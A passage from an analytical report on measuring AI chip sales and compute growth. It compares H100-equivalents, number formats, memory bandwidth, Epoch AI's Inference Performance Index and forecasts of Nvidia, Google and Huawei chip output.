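Nvidia's falling H20 sales also widened the gap between unit growth and compute growth. Leaving the H20 out of both years raises unit growth from 17% to 37%, but compute growth only from 2.7× to 2.8×, because each H20 counts as one unit but adds very little computing power.

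### Reference chips and number formats

Choosing the H100 as the reference chip does not affect growth rates. A B200 performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Nvidia's sales of 3.3 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 8.8 million in 2025 become 1.3 million and 3.5 million B200-equivalents. Growth is 2.7× in either unit because converting divides both years' totals by 2.5.

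The growth rate can depend on which type of operation is counted. AI chips store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but they take up less memory and a chip can process them faster. Epoch AI notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. When it does, the choice of format doesn't affect the growth rate. The approximate ratings of some recent Nvidia chips don't follow this pattern.

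| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.3 | No 4-bit mode | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1 | 2 | No 4-bit mode | 3.35 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17 | 50 | 22 |

Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second, excluding the speed-up from skipping zeros, and bandwidth is in terabytes per second. The Rubin's 4-bit figure is Nvidia's rating for inference, and the rating for training is 35.

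The B300 is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 or 16 bits, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. The Rubin is 3.3 times as fast as the B300 at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Applying these ratings to the same unit sales gives the following growth rates.

| Measure of Nvidia's sales | 2024–25 | 2025–26, projected |
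|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| 8-bit operations | 2.7× | 2.2× |
| Fastest available format | 5.4× | 2.9× |
| Speed × bits ("total processing performance") | 3.2× | 2.8× |

The third row uses 4-bit speed for chips that support it and 8-bit speed for the rest. Its 5.4× growth in 2025 would be realistic only if customers had moved all their work to 4 bits as soon as they received Blackwell chips.

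Real systems also gain less from 4-bit numbers than the ratings suggest. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 NVL72, the rack version of the B300, produced up to 65 times as much output per GPU as an H100 when both used 8 bits, and up to 100 times as much when the GB300 used 4 bits. Switching to 4 bits therefore raised output by about 50%, although the B300's 4-bit rating is three times its 8-bit rating. The comparison is rough because each figure is a maximum and the two may come from different operating conditions.

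### The H20 and memory bandwidth

The H20 computes far more slowly than the H100, but its memory bandwidth is about 20% higher. In 2024 the H20 made up 25% of Nvidia's packages, 4% of its 8-bit computing power and 24% of its memory bandwidth.

Computing speed and memory both matter because a language model runs in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes many tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer one token at a time. IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) explains that computing speed limits prefill and memory limits decode.

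Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each. To write one token, the GPU has to read all 40 gigabytes from memory. An H100 can do this 84 times a second and an H20 100 times, so a single user would get answers slightly faster from the H20.

Each time a GPU reads the model's weights from memory, it can write a token for many users, but every user adds computation. On paper, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 users and 3,700 tokens per second. The H100 can continue to about 300 users and 25,000 tokens per second, almost seven times the H20's output. These figures leave out prompts and the memory that each conversation needs. The H20 can therefore be anything from slightly better than an H100 to far worse, depending on how a company uses it.

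The H20's low price per unit of bandwidth helps explain why Chinese companies bought so many despite its high price per H100-equivalent. The H20 cost roughly $3,000 per terabyte per second, compared with $8,400 for an H100.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the US. The roughly 1.5 million H20s sold in 2024 and 2025 have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million H100s. China's share would therefore be higher if measured by bandwidth.

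### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Memory bandwidth alone is also a poor measure of inference capacity. Across Nvidia's sales, it grew more slowly than computing power in 2025, which would suggest that inference capacity did too. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, reached the opposite conclusion using an index that accounts for computing speed, memory and the links between chips.

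The Inference Performance Index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle, in GB300-equivalents. The workload is agentic, meaning that a model takes many steps, uses tools and repeatedly refers back to what it has done. Memory and links affect the result to the extent that they limit this work, so their importance depends on the workload and the rest of the system.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results that indicate how much they matter:

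- A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit computing speed.
- A GB300 in an NVL72 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although both use the same silicon.

The second difference comes from the links between GPUs. A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, which constantly exchange data. Fast connections join 72 GPUs in an NVL72 but only eight in an ordinary server.

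Links explain only part of the first result. Without the 1.9× advantage, a B300 in an eight-GPU server still has about 13 times the capacity of an H100. One likely reason is memory capacity. In agentic work, a GPU keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recalculate them. SemiAnalysis notes that in long conversations this cache can fill the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which forces the system to move some of the cache to slower storage.

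Adding memory increases the space for the cache by a larger proportion than the total, because the model takes up a fixed amount. If a model needs 480 gigabytes, eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes in total, have 160 left for the cache. Eight B300s, with 2,304 gigabytes, have 1,824 left. The B300s have 3.6 times as much memory as the H100s, but more than 11 times as much room for conversations.

Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The agentic inference capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose about 1.8× (4.6 ÷ 2.6). The growth rates also imply that chips sold in that year provided 78% of all inference capacity and 62% of computing power.

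A rough count of Blackwells gives a similar result. If a GB300 provides as much inference capacity as 25 H100s, Hoppers contribute little to the total, and capacity should grow about as fast as the stock of Blackwells. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia had sold about 1.4 million Blackwells by mid-2025. If it kept selling them at its February-to-April rate throughout the first half of 2026, the total reached about 6.1 million, or 4.4 times as many. The count leaves out TPUs and treats all Blackwells alike, so the close match is partly luck.

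The same reasoning may explain why Li expects growth to slow. Replacing Hoppers with Blackwells raises average performance a lot while Hoppers are still a large share of the stock, but the effect fades once Blackwells make up most of it. Growth could stay high if Rubin is another large improvement, as measured by the index.

### What the index leaves uncertain

The index relies on modeled performance, and measured gaps between chips vary widely. SemiAnalysis' maximum for a GB300 over an H100 is 65×, well above the index's 25× for the same comparison. The maximum comes from the conditions that most favor the newer system, while the index has to represent a broader range of use.

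Results also depend on how quickly each user needs an answer. In November 2026 the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, and Nexithon Technologies summarized them. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total and 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second in total and 161 for each user. Total output was 61 times higher with 1,536 requests than with five on the same type of hardware.

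Software and storage can increase capacity without any new GPUs. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. Adding a shared storage tier for the cache raised output per GPU-hour to 3.7 times the level with high-bandwidth memory alone. Without that tier, 60% of the prefill work was spent reprocessing text. An index that leaves out such improvements can miss much of the growth in capacity, but including them means it no longer measures only chip sales.

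No single workload represents all uses of AI. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how the ratio of computation to memory use varies between chatbots and agents that operate a computer, and between kinds of model. For similar reasons, the university benchmark described in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) maps cost and speed for each type of work instead of producing single-number rankings.

These limits are the main reason to keep H100-equivalents. Anyone can calculate H100-equivalents from published specifications, and old figures don't need revising when people start using AI differently. They also suit training better than an index built around agents. Epoch AI still considers operations per second the most useful single measure. A forecaster can report H100-equivalents as the main figure and add an inference estimate for a stated workload.

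### Choosing a measure

Measuring demand on different parts of the supply chain requires different units. Compute dies, adjusted for size, indicate demand for wafers; packages, adjusted for area, indicate demand for CoWoS; and gigabytes indicate demand for HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) converts chip sales into all three. In 2025 Nvidia's package count rose by 17%, but its die count and memory capacity roughly doubled, so a forecast based on packages would have missed most of the extra work for suppliers.

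H100-equivalents are the best simple measure of training capacity, provided they are calculated for the number format developers use. The format matters more from 2026, because Rubin improves 8-bit speed about twice as much as 16-bit speed. Training also uses chips installed in earlier years, so a capacity forecast has to add annual sales to the chips already running.

The index is a better measure of inference capacity than computing power, particularly when a new generation has more memory or faster links. The choice of measure can change conclusions about shortages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Assuming that supply was growing at 2.6× a year instead of 4.6× would make any such gap look larger.

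Chip power is more useful than H100-equivalents for estimating electricity demand, because newer chips do more work per watt. The total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold grew 2.7× in 2025, while their maximum power use only doubled. A data center typically needs about twice the combined power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so the 9.5 gigawatts of chips projected for 2026 would need about 19 gigawatts of data center capacity. For comparison, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that all the AI chips sold before Epoch AI's January release needed over 10 gigawatts.

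Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has a measure for buyers with a fixed power supply: how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. This measure combines the electricity and inference questions, but it can't be calculated from shipments alone because it requires tests of complete systems.

Revenue growth can be calculated from units and average prices, as long as the prices are those the chip maker receives. Google's TPUs are harder to value because Google keeps some and sells others. Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays its supplier, which is probably less than half of what outside buyers pay, and plans to adjust this value as Google sells more to other companies. If Google sold more of its TPUs instead of keeping them, spending on TPUs would appear to grow even if production didn't.

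### The forecasts compared

The forecasts in the earlier sections counted different things, so their growth rates are not directly comparable.

| Estimate or forecast | Unit counted | Main input | Assumed growth | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, 2023 | H100s | Nvidia's production plans | 3–4× in 2024 | Count for 2023 was too low |
| Forum writer, 2024 | H100-equivalents, then GPUs | Revenue, then packaging capacity | About 60–75% in 2025 | Higher price of Blackwells |
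| Epoch AI on Nvidia | Packages, by model | Revenue and prices | None, covers past sales | Blackwell price and revenue split |
| Nvidia's guidance | Dies in 2025, mostly dollars since | Orders and expected supply | About 75% in fiscal 2028 revenue | Converting dollars or dies into packages |
| TrendForce on Nvidia, 2026 | High-end GPUs | Supply chain | About 26% in 2026 | Growth in Blackwell output |
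| KeyBanc and Nomura on Rubin | GPUs, probably as produced | CoWoS capacity and parts | None, Rubin's first year | Speed of the production increase |
| Epoch AI on Google | TPUs | Broadcom's revenue and estimated prices | None, covers past sales | Mix and price of TPU models |
| Epoch AI on Amazon | Trainium2s | Chips at two sites | None, covers past deployments | Share of chips at other sites |
| Epoch AI on Huawei, 2026 | Ascends | Supplies of dies and memory | About 90% in 2026 | Stock of foreign memory |
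| Dean, 2025 | H100-equivalents | Silicon production and chip efficiency | 2.25× a year | Production grew faster in 2025 |
| Epoch AI's trend | H100-equivalents | Past sales | 3.3×, later 2.5× a year | Choice of starting year |

TrendForce's 26% growth for 2026 is closer to Dean's 2.25× than it looks. Average performance per Nvidia GPU should rise by about 1.55× that year, so 26% more GPUs would provide about twice as much computing power (1.26 × 1.55).

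The difference could be even larger in 2027. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's unit shipments to grow by 18%. If three-quarters of those GPUs were Rubins and the rest Blackwells, the average per GPU would rise from 3.0 H100-equivalents to 6.9, and the total computing power Nvidia sold would grow 2.7×. DIGITIMES's forecast is therefore compatible with the 2.5× trend in computing power that You reported, if Nvidia can switch to Rubin that quickly.
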